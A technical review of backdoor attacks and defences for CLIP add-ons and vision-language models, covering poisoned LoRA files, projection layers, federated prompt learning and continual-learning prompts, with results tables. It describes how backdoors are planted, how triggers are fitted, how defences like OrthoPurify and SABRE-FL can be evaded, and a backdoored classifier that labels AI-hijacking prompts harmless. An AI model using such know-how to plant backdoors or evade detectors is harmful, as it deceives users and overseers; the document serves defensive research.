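Nobody seems to have attacked these modules directly, but the prompt attacks show that a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features can be backdoored. With a fixed prompt, CLIP's class vectors act as a linear classifier, so BadCLIP's fixed-prompt version, which succeeded on 95.31% of triggered images from seen classes, is an example. A classifier trained directly might do better, since its weights need not be vectors that the text encoder can produce. Bai and colleagues list a linear classifier as an alternative that works with little data but doesn't generalise, though they report no experiment on one.

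BadCLIP's attack on CoCoOp's context generator also suggests that CLIP-Adapter could be backdoored. Both are two-layer networks that receive the frozen image vector, and in BadCLIP the context generator turned a small shift in that vector into a large change in its output. CLIP-Adapter's output is used differently, so a backdoor there may not work as well.

Even when an encoder has a backdoor, whether a trigger works can depend on the classifier. Carlini and Terzis found that a poisoned CLIP model could be vulnerable when used with text prompts but not when used with a linear classifier trained on its features. They had no explanation, but one possibility is that the trigger still shifted the features and the trained classifier gave that shift little weight.

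### What LoRA can do that the others can't

LoRA changes the computation that produces the features. If the frozen encoder gives a dog image with the trigger the same coordinates as a clean one, (1.0, 0.02), a module after the encoder cannot tell them apart. A LoRA update in an earlier layer could respond to the trigger before the information is lost and move the image to (1.0, 0.42). It could also move the image vector all the way to "cat", so that the attack would work with an ordinary hand-written prompt. The effect would resemble BadEncoder's, but the file with CLIP's own weights would stay the same.

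LoRA backdoors have worked well in the models described below, although some researchers think the low rank makes them difficult to plant. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), which attacks text-to-image models, argues that a low-rank update favours smooth, general changes and struggles to give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) describes LoRA as often ill-suited to complex patterns in vision. However, a backdoor needs only a few directions if the trigger already has a consistent effect somewhere in the network.

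### Poisoned projection layers

A large vision-language model answers questions about pictures in free text. LLaVA-1.5, a common test model, has three parts: CLIP's ViT-L image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a two-layer *projection* that converts the image features into vectors the language model can use. Developers often adapt such models by training only the projection. *TrojVLM* (2024) showed that an attacker who trains only the projection can make the model insert a chosen phrase into its answer when the image has a trigger. *FreqDoor* (2026) also trains only the projection, with a trigger hidden in the image's frequency content.

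LLaVA's projection, like CLIP-Adapter, sits directly after a frozen image encoder, but it differs in two ways that favour the attacker. It receives 576 vectors, one for each part of the picture, so a small patch can dominate a few of them, while CLIP-Adapter receives a single summary of the whole image. It also has about 21 million parameters, some 160 times as many as the CLIP-Adapter in the table. The attack's success on LLaVA is good evidence that freezing the image encoder doesn't prevent a backdoor, but it doesn't show how well a backdoor would work in a much smaller module.

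These attacks need little poisoned data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA's projection on 3,000 examples to make it output "You have been hacked lol." With 1% of the examples poisoned, or about 30, a corner patch worked every time, a faint overlay of another picture worked 87.5% of the time, and an invisible pattern that differs from image to image worked 57.0% of the time. With about three poisoned examples, all three attacks failed completely. The invisible pattern worked less often at 10% poisoning (37.1%) than at 1%, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

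### OrthoPurify: the directions that carry the backdoor

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed study of what happens inside a poisoned projection. They fine-tuned projections under six attacks, usually poisoning 10% of the examples, and compared the resulting weight changes with those from clean fine-tuning.

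Let Δ*W* be the difference between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the official one. Singular value decomposition splits Δ*W* into directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. The team measured the angles between the top five directions of the backdoored update and the top five of a clean one. An angle near 0° means both updates use the same direction, and an angle near 90° means only one of them does.

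For all six attacks, most of the angles were below 30° and one was above 70°. The change along each ranked direction was nearly the same size with and without the backdoor. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack diverts a few directions from the task to the backdoor rather than adding anything to normal training, and they call this direction hijacking.

This is close to the two-dimensional example. In the usual convention, the directions the team compares are directions in the matrix's input, so a hijacked one corresponds to *v*, an input direction that clean training hardly uses and that poisoned training connects to the attacker's output. But the real backdoor depends more on the rest of the update than the one in the example does. The attack mostly failed when the team kept only the hijacked directions.

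Their defence, OrthoPurify, removes those directions. The defender needs the official projection weights, the suspect projection weights and a small set of clean examples (64 in the main tests).

1. The defender fine-tunes the official projection on the clean examples for eight steps. This is far too short to finish training, but the main directions settle within about two steps.
2. The defender compares the top ten directions of the suspect update with those of this short clean run.
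3. Any direction at an angle above 50° counts as hijacked.
4. The defender subtracts the part of the suspect update that lies along those directions, collected in the matrix *D*:

$$W_{\text{pur}} = W_{\text{bd}} - \Delta W_{\text{bd}}\, D D^{\top}$$

The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one graphics card. The table shows attack success for LLaVA-1.5 on image captions, with two other methods for comparison. The first continues training on 1,000 clean examples, and the second removes as many directions as OrthoPurify but picks them at random from the top ten.

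| Attack | No defence | More clean training | Random directions removed | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 70.7% | 0% |
| Blended overlay | 97.9% | 93.2% | 58.5% | 0% |
| WaNet warping | 98.6% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 0% |
| ISSBA, invisible pattern | 98.4% | 83.6% | 36.9% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 60.0% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 42.7% | 0% |

OrthoPurify also cut attack success to 0% in every test on a second model, Qwen3-VL, and on a question-answering task. The random control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that removing part of any update would break the backdoor. Answer quality on clean images was mostly unchanged. The largest drop was from 70.2 to 61.4, for VLOOD on question answering with LLaVA.

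In the caption tests, OrthoPurify removed between three and seven of the ten directions it compared. It also found directions to remove in every clean model tested, and in one of those cases the question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9. OrthoPurify can therefore repair a model, but a large angle does not prove that the model had a backdoor.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also get past its default setting. The team trained the attack with a penalty on changes outside the directions clean training uses, and OrthoPurify with the 50° threshold then left attack success between 91% and 96%. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought it back to 0%, but reduced caption quality scores of around 120 by up to about nine points. When the penalty was strong enough to hide the directions more thoroughly, the backdoor stopped working. A defender can't measure attack success without knowing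 the trigger, so the safe choice is the lowest threshold that keeps clean quality acceptable, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

In the one test on CLIP itself, ImageNet classification with a ViT-L/14 model, OrthoPurify cut the success rate of a patch attack from 95.29% to 0% and hardly changed accuracy. The paper doesn't specify which of CLIP's weights the attack had changed, so the result can't be assigned to any of the four modules.

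### CleanSight: what the trigger does to attention

Zhang and colleagues studied the same kind of backdoor in the language model, which receives the projection's output. As the model writes each word, it gives every image vector and every word of the question an attention weight that sets how much each contributes to the output. In the middle layers, the question normally gets much more attention than the image. When a trigger was present, attention shifted sharply from the question to the image and concentrated on the parts that contained the trigger.

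This shift seems to cause the attack, not just accompany it. Spreading the attention evenly over the image stopped the backdoor from working, even though the trigger was still there. Changing the pixels, for example by blurring, had much less effect.

CleanSight, their defence, turns the finding into a check on each incoming image. It computes the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the question,

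$$S=\frac{\text{attention on image vectors}}{\text{attention on question words}},$$

separately for every attention head in three middle layers, and compares these ratios with those for 200 clean examples. If they are unusual, the model ignores the image parts with high attention for the rest of the answer. Over six attacks and four datasets, success fell from at least 92% to at most 4.74%. Three attacks designed to avoid the unusual ratios or attention peaks succeeded at most 7.4% of the time.

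Zhang and colleagues reported that TrojVLM had a 0% success rate against CleanSight on the COCO caption dataset, but the OrthoPurify paper, which shares three authors with theirs, reported 11.7% using the official CleanSight code. The difference may be because half the training examples were poisoned for the earlier models and a tenth for the later ones. TrojVLM inserts its phrase into an otherwise normal caption, so it disturbs attention less than attacks that replace the whole answer. CleanSight also made each answer take 50% longer.

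Both papers include tests with LoRA, in which the low rank evidently didn't stop attackers. On LLaVA, patch, overlay and invisible-pattern attacks through LoRA succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and CleanSight reduced this to at most 5.08%. OrthoPurify reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 0% and that of TrojVLM from 100% to 1.56%.

Neither defence carries over directly to every CLIP add-on. CleanSight depends on a language model that divides its attention between a picture and a question, and a CLIP classifier has nothing comparable. OrthoPurify measures the update from official starting weights, which exist for LLaVA's projection but not for a CLIP-Adapter or linear classifier that a company trains from random values. OrthoPurify is easiest to apply to LoRA, because a LoRA file contains the update.

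### What poisoned LoRA files for language models add

People share many LoRA files for language models, and several studies have measured how these files can be poisoned. The studies cover only text, but they provide useful figures for small add-ons.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 files for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their task was to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system, and the backdoor made the model call such a prompt harmless if it began with a reference to a certain technical document. There were 546 clean training examples. Up to ten poisoned ones had practically no effect, and the attack then became effective over a narrow range:

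| Poisoned examples | Average attack success, three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

A reliable attack needed poisoned examples to make up about 4% of the training data. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed at around 95% throughout. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, needed fewer poisoned examples, and 15 were enough. Attack success also rose with rank: with 25 poisoned examples, it averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. In a different test, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) measured success rates between 84.85% and 88.89% for three attacks through LoRA on a model with 3 billion parameters.

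Lelle attributes the variation between runs to which examples happened to be poisoned. But the random seed also changed the starting weights and the order of the training data, so these causes can't be separated in this experiment. The variation is a minor problem for an attacker, who can train several versions and publish the one that works best. It matters more for research, because a single run near the threshold could make the same attack look weak or strong.

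Lelle tried two ways of detecting the poisoned files. One puts various phrases in front of test prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers unusually often. It caught all 30 poisoned files when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, and 25 or 26, depending on the measure, when none did. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only four clean files, so the true false-alarm rate could still be substantial.

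The other method looks only at how the size of the update varies between parts of the network, without running the model. It separated clean and poisoned files perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model it scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5, because the random starting weights affected the measurement more than the poisoning did. Even within the smaller model, a threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned file at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A scanner for CLIP add-ons using this kind of measurement would probably need separate calibration for each CLIP version and each size of add-on.

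## BadPromptFL, SABRE-FL and ShadowFPT: one malicious contributor among many

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker trains the whole add-on. In *federated prompt learning*, many participants train a prompt together, and an attacker controls only some of them. Hospitals might use it to train a shared prompt when they can't show each other their patients' images.

### How a round works

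Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PromptFL*, introduced the method for CLIP. Each participant downloads the frozen CLIP model once, and a central server then runs the training in rounds:

1. The server sends every participant the current prompt.
2. Each participant trains the prompt on its own images, with both encoders frozen.
3. Each participant sends its new prompt back and keeps its images.
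4. The server averages the prompts, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

Sharing a prompt takes very little communication. Guo and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model with 100 million parameters for 100 rounds means transferring 40 gigabytes in each direction, while a prompt of four context vectors needs less than a megabyte each way. Prompt learning also works better than fine-tuning the whole model when participants have very different data. In an extreme test on Caltech101, the shared prompt scored 94.12% and the jointly fine-tuned model scored 29.89%.

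The server never sees the images, which protects privacy but also means that it can't check what anyone trained on.

### What averaging does to one poisoned prompt

Averaging weakens each contribution. Take a single number in the prompt, with invented values. It starts at 0, which suits the honest participants' images, but the attacker wants it to be 1. In each round, local training moves it halfway from its current value to the value that the participant's training favours. In the first round, 19 honest participants send back 0 and the attacker sends 0.5, so the average is

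$$\frac{19\times 0+0.5}{20}=0.025$$

The attacker could get the full 0.5 in one round by sending 10 instead. But that is 20 times what training would produce, and a server can easily reject or shrink such an extreme value.

Later rounds depend on whether clean images give honest participants a reason to move the number back.

| Malicious participants | After 1 round | After 20 rounds, honest participants pull back | After 20 rounds, honest participants leave it alone |
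|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

If honest participants keep pulling the number towards 0, a lone attacker never gets it above 0.05, however long training lasts. But honest participants return the number unchanged if their images hardly depend on it, and then the attacker's small pushes add up. A backdoor can therefore survive averaging in parts of the prompt that clean images barely use, like the neglected direction *v* in the adapter example.

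An attacker can also control more participants, as in BadPromptFL, or find a trigger so strong that the prompt has to change very little, as in ShadowFPT.

### BadPromptFL: attackers who share a trigger

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, assume that several malicious participants cooperate. Their trigger is faint noise over the whole image, with the same limit of 8 as BAPLe's. Each malicious participant minimises

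$$\mathcal L(P,\delta)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{clean}(P)-\lambda\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(P,c_t)\big)$$

where *P* is the prompt, δ the trigger and *c<sub>t</sub>* the name of the target class. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second rewards similarity between a triggered image's vector and the target's class vector, and λ sets the balance. Training alternates between the prompt and the trigger.

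The malicious participants send the server only their prompts. After each round, they privately average their triggers and use the result in the next round, so they all push the shared prompt in a similar direction.

The experiments ran for 100 rounds on eight datasets, with six images per class for each participant. The paper doesn't state what share of participants was malicious in the main tests. A separate test on four datasets varied the share from 10% to 40%, and attack success was usually close to 100% once the share exceeded 20%.

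The table gives the main results for CLIP ViT-B/16. "Even data" means that all participants have a similar mix of classes, and "uneven data" means that each has different classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack* | Clean accuracy, attack* | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.94% | 95.94% | 92.17% | 92.17% |
| FGVCAircraft | 42.78% | 43.29% | 85.54% | 95.08% |
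| StanfordCars | 82.15% | 82.27% | 83.36% | 86.63% |
| OxfordPets | 93.68% | 92.97% | 63.26% | 68.22% |
| Oxford Flowers | 97.85% | 97.12% | 83.48% | 95.45% |
| EuroSAT | 82.27% | 82.26% | 97.49% | 99.52% |
| UCF101 | 85.62% | 85.54% | 90.35% | 95.35% |
| DTD | 74.17% | 73.05% | 67.38% | 71.45% |

*With even data.

Attack success averages 83% with even data and 88% with uneven data. With even data, the attack lowers clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The loss with uneven data is harder to judge because, for two datasets, the paper reports exactly the same accuracy for a prompt trained without an attack as for untrained CLIP, which looks like a copying error.

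The attack reaches a high success rate within the first 10 to 20 rounds. An attacker could therefore achieve much of this effect by participating only briefly, although Zhang and colleagues don't test whether the backdoor lasts after the malicious participants leave.

They also don't report how often the finished trigger works on a prompt that only honest participants trained. The attackers fit the noise to CLIP over many rounds, so the trigger might often work without any poisoning.

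### Robust averaging against BadPromptFL

A server can use a *robust aggregation* rule instead of a plain average to limit the influence of unusual or suspicious updates. Zhang and colleagues tested four alternatives on five of the datasets, with uneven data. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| Server's method | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | Attack success, ResNet-50 |
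|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| MKrum: favours prompts close to the majority | 81.8% | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| Differential privacy: adds noise to updates | 60.5% | 64.3% | 59.6% |
| FoolsGold: gives less weight to participants with similar updates | 57.2% | 34.6% | 28.7% |
| Multi Metric: combines several measures of unusual updates | 81.3% | 28.8% | 89.0% |

CLIP without a trained prompt averages 64.3% on these datasets with the same encoder, so participants would have been better off not training a prompt than training one with differential privacy or FoolsGold.

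Multi Metric is more promising. On ViT-B/16, it cut attack success to 6.2% or less on three datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. But attack success was still 87.82% on Oxford Flowers, and on ResNet-50 the method hardly helped. A server operator without the trigger couldn't determine whether the defense had worked.

### SABRE-FL's attack: separate triggers

*SABRE-FL*, by Khan, Chandio and Anwar, appeared in June 2025, two months before BadPromptFL. It adapts BadCLIP's noise trigger and context generator to federated training. By default, a quarter of the participants are malicious. Each malicious participant learns its own trigger, which changes pixel values by at most 4.

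The attack was much less reliable than BadCLIP. Its success rate on triggered images was 93.9% for aircraft, but only 41.7% for flowers, 34.8% for textures, 20.6% for food and 16.3% for pets. Clean accuracy fell by three points on flowers and hardly changed elsewhere. When at least half the participants were malicious, attack success exceeded 80% on most datasets.

Khan, Chandio and Anwar attribute the lower rates to dilution by honest participants. The separate triggers may lower the rates further, because malicious participants who train on different patterns reinforce each other less than those in BadPromptFL do. The aircraft result may be so high because CLIP separates the classes poorly. Its clean accuracy was only 32.8%, so a small perturbation could change many answers.

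### SABRE-FL's defence: looking at embeddings

In SABRE-FL, participants keep their images and labels but must send the server their image embeddings, the vectors that CLIP's frozen image encoder produces. The server looks for signs of the trigger in these embeddings.

The detector is a small two-layer network. Khan, Chandio and Anwar trained it in advance on embeddings of Caltech101 images, some clean and some with triggers made by their own attack. It labels each embedding *z* as clean (0) or triggered (1), and the server computes a score for each participant *k*:

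$$S_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}D(z_j^k)$$

This is the share of the participant's *n<sub>k</sub>* embeddings that the detector *D* flags. The server assumes that *m* participants are malicious, leaves out the *m* most suspicious ones and averages the prompts from the rest.

The table compares attack success under this defence and under four rules that inspect only the prompts. For each number in the prompt, trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, and median takes the middle value. Norm bounding shrinks unusually large updates. FLAME groups similar updates, removes those that look malicious, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.

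| Defence | Flowers | Pets | Textures | Aircraft | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 16.3% | 34.8% | 93.9% | 20.6% | 41.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3% | 5.6% | 31.0% | 83.1% | 6.4% | 27.7% |
| Median | 10.4% | 5.3% | 28.1% | 79.4% | 5.5% | 25.7% |
| Norm bounding | 22.0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 86.2% | 17.2% | 37.1% |
| FLAME | 3.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 16.4% | 3.2% | 8.0% |
| SABRE-FL | 1.1% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.9% | 4.4% |

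SABRE-FL does best on every dataset, and its average clean accuracy stays within half a point of the undefended prompt's. A detector trained on flowers instead of Caltech101 works about as well. But FLAME comes fairly close without requiring embeddings, so SABRE-FL is worth using only if the extra protection justifies the privacy lost by sharing them.

That loss could be considerable. Guo and colleagues had argued that federated prompts protect privacy partly because they don't directly contain image embeddings. Khan, Chandio and Anwar reply to such concerns that a frozen, general-purpose encoder isn't trained to preserve the details of individual images, though they acknowledge that methods for reconstructing data are improving. But the server may not need to reconstruct an image. It can compare the image's embedding with any phrase, as CLIP does when it classifies a picture, and so learn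 roughly what the image shows.

A more basic problem is that malicious participants choose which embeddings to send, and the paper describes no check that these come from the images used in training. A participant could train on triggered images and submit embeddings of clean ones, which the detector would not flag. The results therefore apply to attackers who submit embeddings of the images they trained on.

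The defence also did worse when participants had very different data. At the most uneven setting tested, attack success on aircraft was 89.6% with SABRE-FL and 81.3% without it. On food, it was 37.3% with the defence and 56.7% without it. One possible reason is that the detector makes more mistakes on some classes than others. If one honest participant has most of the images in such a class, the server may exclude that participant and keep a malicious one.

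With 32 participants, SABRE-FL cut the attack's success rate from 89.9% to 24.7% on aircraft and from 46.8% to 14.1% on textures. The reduced rates are still well above those in the table.

The server also needs a reasonable estimate of *m*. Excluding one or two honest participants along with the malicious ones did little harm in most tests. Missing malicious participants did more harm. Attack success on textures rose from 11.3% when one was missed to 25.5% when four were.

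### ShadowFPT: one malicious participant out of 20

*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on its trigger, a learned patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner of the image. An attacker can fit the patch to CLIP's frozen image encoder before joint training begins, because the encoder is public. Training the patch moves the vectors of patched images towards the target class, both at the encoder's output and in its intermediate layers.

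In each round, the malicious participant refits the patch to the current shared prompt. It then trains its copy of the prompt on clean and patched images and uploads only the prompt. Because the patch has already moved the images towards the target, the prompt should need only a small change to complete the attack.

Training ran for 20 rounds with 20 participants, one of them malicious. Each participant had images from five classes that nobody else had. On Caltech101 with learned text prompts, the attack had a success rate of 90.36%, compared with 19.81% for A3FL, the strongest of eight rival attacks in this setting. A3FL was designed for ordinary federated learning and adapts its trigger to expected changes in the shared model.

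Both figures are averages over nine ways of combining the prompts:

| Server's method | A3FL | ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 64.58% | 92.41% |
| Krum: selects a prompt close to the others | 0.17% | 84.71% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.14% | 94.73% |
| LaSA: filters updates layer by layer | 0.08% | 90.79% |
| FoolsGold | 0.00% | 83.76% |
| FLTrust: compares updates with one from trusted data | 19.35% | 92.54% |
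| FLAME | 0.34% | 93.74% |
| CRFL: limits the model's size and adds noise | 0.00% | 87.76% |
| Bucketing: averages small groups before combining them | 91.64% | 92.80% |
| Average | 19.81% | 90.36% |

ShadowFPT's lead is 28 points with a plain average, compared with the headline figure of 71. Most of the headline gain comes from defences that stop A3FL almost completely but barely affect ShadowFPT, such as FLAME, which did well in the *SABRE-FL* tests.

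For these results, the attacker prepared the patch using 100 ImageNet classes. When the attacker had only its own images, the attack's average success rate was 84.28%. ShadowFPT also worked on datasets of flowers and human actions, and with learned prompts on the image side or on both the image and text sides. Its success rate averaged 97.67% over the nine combinations of dataset and prompt type, compared with 34.56% for the best rival method in each combination.

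#### What the patch contributes

Zhai and colleagues removed parts of the attack on Caltech101 to see how much each contributed. Average success was 21.32% with a randomly initialised trigger, and 49.75% with the prepared patch but no attack during the joint training. In the second case, nearly half of the patched images went to the target class even though nobody had poisoned the prompt, which implies that much of this "backdoor" lies in the trigger and the public encoder.

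The other 40 points are harder to attribute because the full attack both refits the patch and poisons the prompt during the rounds, while the reduced version appears to omit both steps. Refitting the patch but submitting an unpoisoned prompt would show how much the poisoning adds.

#### Whether the uploaded prompt looks ordinary

Zhai and colleagues plotted the uploaded prompts in two dimensions. The malicious prompt lay close to the centre of the honest ones, while those from other attacks were clear outliers. The result under Krum also suggests that the malicious prompt resembles the honest ones, since Krum tends to discard prompts that differ from the rest. But neither result is conclusive. The plot leaves out most of the prompt's dimensions, and a patch that works on honest prompts could partly succeed under Krum even if the server rejected the malicious one.

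Zhai and colleagues discuss SABRE-FL but don't test ShadowFPT against it. The patch changes image embeddings strongly, so a detector might flag it if the attacker submitted embeddings of patched images. But SABRE-FL trained its detector on faint noise, not patches, and the attacker could send clean embeddings instead.

The comparison has other gaps. None of the eight rival attacks was designed for prompts, and the paper doesn't include BadPromptFL. It compares ShadowFPT's clean accuracy with that of other attacks but not with that of an unattacked prompt. On flowers with text prompts, ShadowFPT scored 60.85% and A3FL 66.63%, so the loss of clean accuracy isn't always small. The paper also reports no error bars or repeated runs to show how much the results vary.

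### One data supplier in a sequence

An attacker may be unable to train the prompt. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, AAAI 2025) considers a company that buys images from many suppliers and trains the prompts itself.

The company uses *continual learning*, in which a model learns new classes over time without keeping the old data. Its base model is a frozen vision transformer, usually an ImageNet-trained one rather than CLIP's. The model also has a pool of learned prompts, and in most of the systems tested, it selects the few that best match each incoming image.

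The attacker supplies the images for one class, which is also the target class, and adds a noise pattern to at most 25 of them. It can't see the company's model or influence the training. It doesn't change any labels, and the images show the target class, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. When using the backdoor, the attacker makes the noise three times as strong.

To prepare the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute model on its own images and a public dataset. The attacker keeps updating the substitute's prompts while fitting the trigger, to imitate the company's later training. The finished trigger makes the company's model select particular prompts from the pool, and these prompts lead the model to predict the target class.

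Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack against six continual-learning methods on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. When the classes arrived in ten batches, attack success was between 94.66% and 99.56%. With 20 batches, it was at least 93.79% for five methods and 71.27% for CODA-Prompt, which mixes all the prompts in the pool instead of choosing a few, so clean prompts still influence the answer on triggered images. On a set of bird photographs, attack success reached 100%. Clean accuracy never fell by much more than one point.

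The study also tests its triggers on models with no backdoor, a baseline that many prompt attacks lack. Triggers fitted with the usual loss worked on 34% to 97% of images even on these clean models. That loss rewards any increase in the target's lead over the other classes, so it can produce an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues switched to a loss that scores the target class independently, and success on clean models fell to 0% in all four tests. The high success rates in the main experiments therefore depend on the poisoned training data.

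In *Attack On Prompt* (2024), the longer version of the paper, five poisoned images were enough for a 91.86% success rate with ten batches and a method called L2P.

It also tests several defences on L2P. Neural Cleanse and STRIP missed the backdoor, and ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 clean images left attack success at 97% or more. Feature Shift Tuning, which resets the final classifier and trains it to differ from the old one, cut attack success to 0%. But it lowered clean accuracy from about 62% to 57% at best, and to about 41% in one test with half as many images. The method also requires the company to keep images from every supplier, which the privacy rules in this scenario forbid.

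A less demanding check would look at which prompts the model selects. It repeatedly selects the same prompts for triggered images, while its selections for clean images are spread more evenly. *Attack On Prompt* proposes watching for this pattern, or deleting prompts that are rarely selected for clean images, but doesn't test either idea.

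## Whether the backdoor sits in the add-on or in the trigger

ShadowFPT's patch made the model assign nearly half of the test images to the target class before anyone had poisoned the prompt. BadCLIP, BAPLe and BadPromptFL also optimise their triggers against a publicly available encoder, and a trigger fitted that closely to an encoder may cause misclassification even when the add-on is clean. If so, a 99% success rate doesn't show that the attacker planted a backdoor in the add-on.

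### Patterns that fool an unmodified CLIP

An attacker using a universal adversarial perturbation only has to add the pattern to the images, without interfering with the victim's training or supplying an add-on.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, made such patterns for CLIP encoders that they hadn't used in training. (They are a different group from the one behind BadVisualPrompt.) They gathered up to 64 public encoders of the CLIP type and trained a single pattern in one pass through ImageNet. At each step, their program picks a few encoders from the pool, favouring those that the pattern doesn't fool yet. It then adjusts the pattern to move each image's vector away from where it was:

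$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 12$$

The limit of 12, on a scale of 0 to 255, is three times BadCLIP's and 1.5 times BAPLe's. The team tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool, including five from OpenAI.

| Encoders in the pool | Average success, eight datasets | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
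| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

Success here means the share of its accuracy that the model loses. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, success is 75%, whatever the wrong answers are. The team found that CLIP encoders associate the patterns with unrelated concepts such as cheese, so the errors probably favour some classes, but the attacker hasn't chosen those classes.

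A backdoor has to produce one chosen class. For that, X-Transfer has a targeted version, which moves the image vectors towards the vector of a phrase *t* that the attacker picks:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)\big]$$

Huang, Erfani and colleagues report that targeted patterns behave consistently with the others, and they show one that steers a vision-language model towards a chosen description. But the 75.6% is not a targeted rate. Forcing one particular class is harder than causing just any error, because the target class has to outscore every other class, including the correct one.

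However, X-Transfer had to work on unfamiliar encoders, while the attackers in the prompt papers know which encoder the victim uses. ShadowFPT's patch is closer to their situation because Zhai and colleagues prepare it for one known encoder, with nearly the same targeted objective as X-Transfer. The patch is in effect a targeted universal perturbation confined to a corner of the image. Its 49.75% success rate on unpoisoned prompts shows that making clean CLIP predict a chosen class is feasible, at least with a visible patch.

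### The clean-add-on control

One experiment separates the two explanations. It runs the same triggered images through the same frozen encoder twice, once with a clean add-on trained on the same data and once with the poisoned one. The difference is the add-on's contribution:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{success}(\delta,\ \text{poisoned add-on})-\text{success}(\delta,\ \text{clean add-on})$$

Take two invented attacks on a task with ten equally common classes.

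| | Success, clean add-on | Success, poisoned add-on | Add-on's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 99% | 89 points |
| Attack B | 85% | 99% | 14 points |

Attack A's trigger has no effect if the user has a clean add-on. The 10% are images that already belong to the target class, if the count includes them. Attack B works almost as well without the poisoned add-on, so most of its effect comes from an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The two attacks would look identical in a paper that reported only the 99%.

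The 14 points in attack B measure what a user would gain by replacing the add-on, but they don't capture everything the add-on can do. Success can't exceed 100%, so when the trigger is already strong, the add-on can add little to the success rate, even if it would also respond to a much weaker trigger.

The result also depends on which clean add-on the researcher picks, so a careful test would use several. With unpoisoned prompts, ShadowFPT's prepared patch succeeded 25.17% of the time when the server combined the prompts with Krum and 31.99% with FLTrust, compared with the average of 49.75% over nine methods.

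The trigger has to stay the same in both runs. Fitting a new trigger to the clean add-on is also worth doing, as a separate test of whether the attacker needed to poison anything.

### BadVisualPrompt reports the control

Huang and colleagues ran this control for BadVisualPrompt, including for the triggers they optimised. The table shows CIFAR10 results for learned patches in the centre of the image. Patch sizes refer to the original 32 by 32 image.

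| Model | Patch | Images poisoned | Success, clean border | Success, backdoored border | Border's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2 by 2 | 5% | 10.20% | 99.82% | 89.6 points |
| CLIP | 4 by 4 | 5% | 9.97% | 99.94% | 90.0 points |
| CLIP | 2 by 2 | 15% | 10.12% | 99.94% | 89.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 2 by 2 | 5% | 15.15% | 28.33% | 13.2 points |
| ResNet-50 | 4 by 4 | 5% | 26.60% | 61.56% | 35.0 points |
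| ResNet-50 | 2 by 2 | 15% | 15.16% | 62.26% | 47.1 points |

On CLIP, the results match attack A at all three settings.

In the ResNet-50 rows, either enlarging the patch or tripling the share of poisoned images raises success from 28% to about 62%, and only the clean-border control distinguishes the two changes. The larger patch also raises success on the clean border, which accounts for about 11 of the 33 extra points. With more poisoning, success on the clean border doesn't change, so the whole gain comes from the backdoored border.

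Other attacks on CLIP may not give the same result. A 4 by 4 colour patch has only 48 values to optimise, even though it covers 28 by 28 pixels once the image is enlarged. ShadowFPT's patch is only slightly bigger on the enlarged image but has 3,072 values, and BadCLIP's noise has 150,528. A trigger with that many values has far more scope to exploit the encoder directly.

### ShadowFPT comes close

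ShadowFPT's ablation on Caltech101 is nearly the same experiment. The full attack beat the prepared patch alone by 41 points on average and by 60 points with Krum. These gaps are probably upper limits on the prompt's contribution, because only the full attack appears to refit the patch during training.

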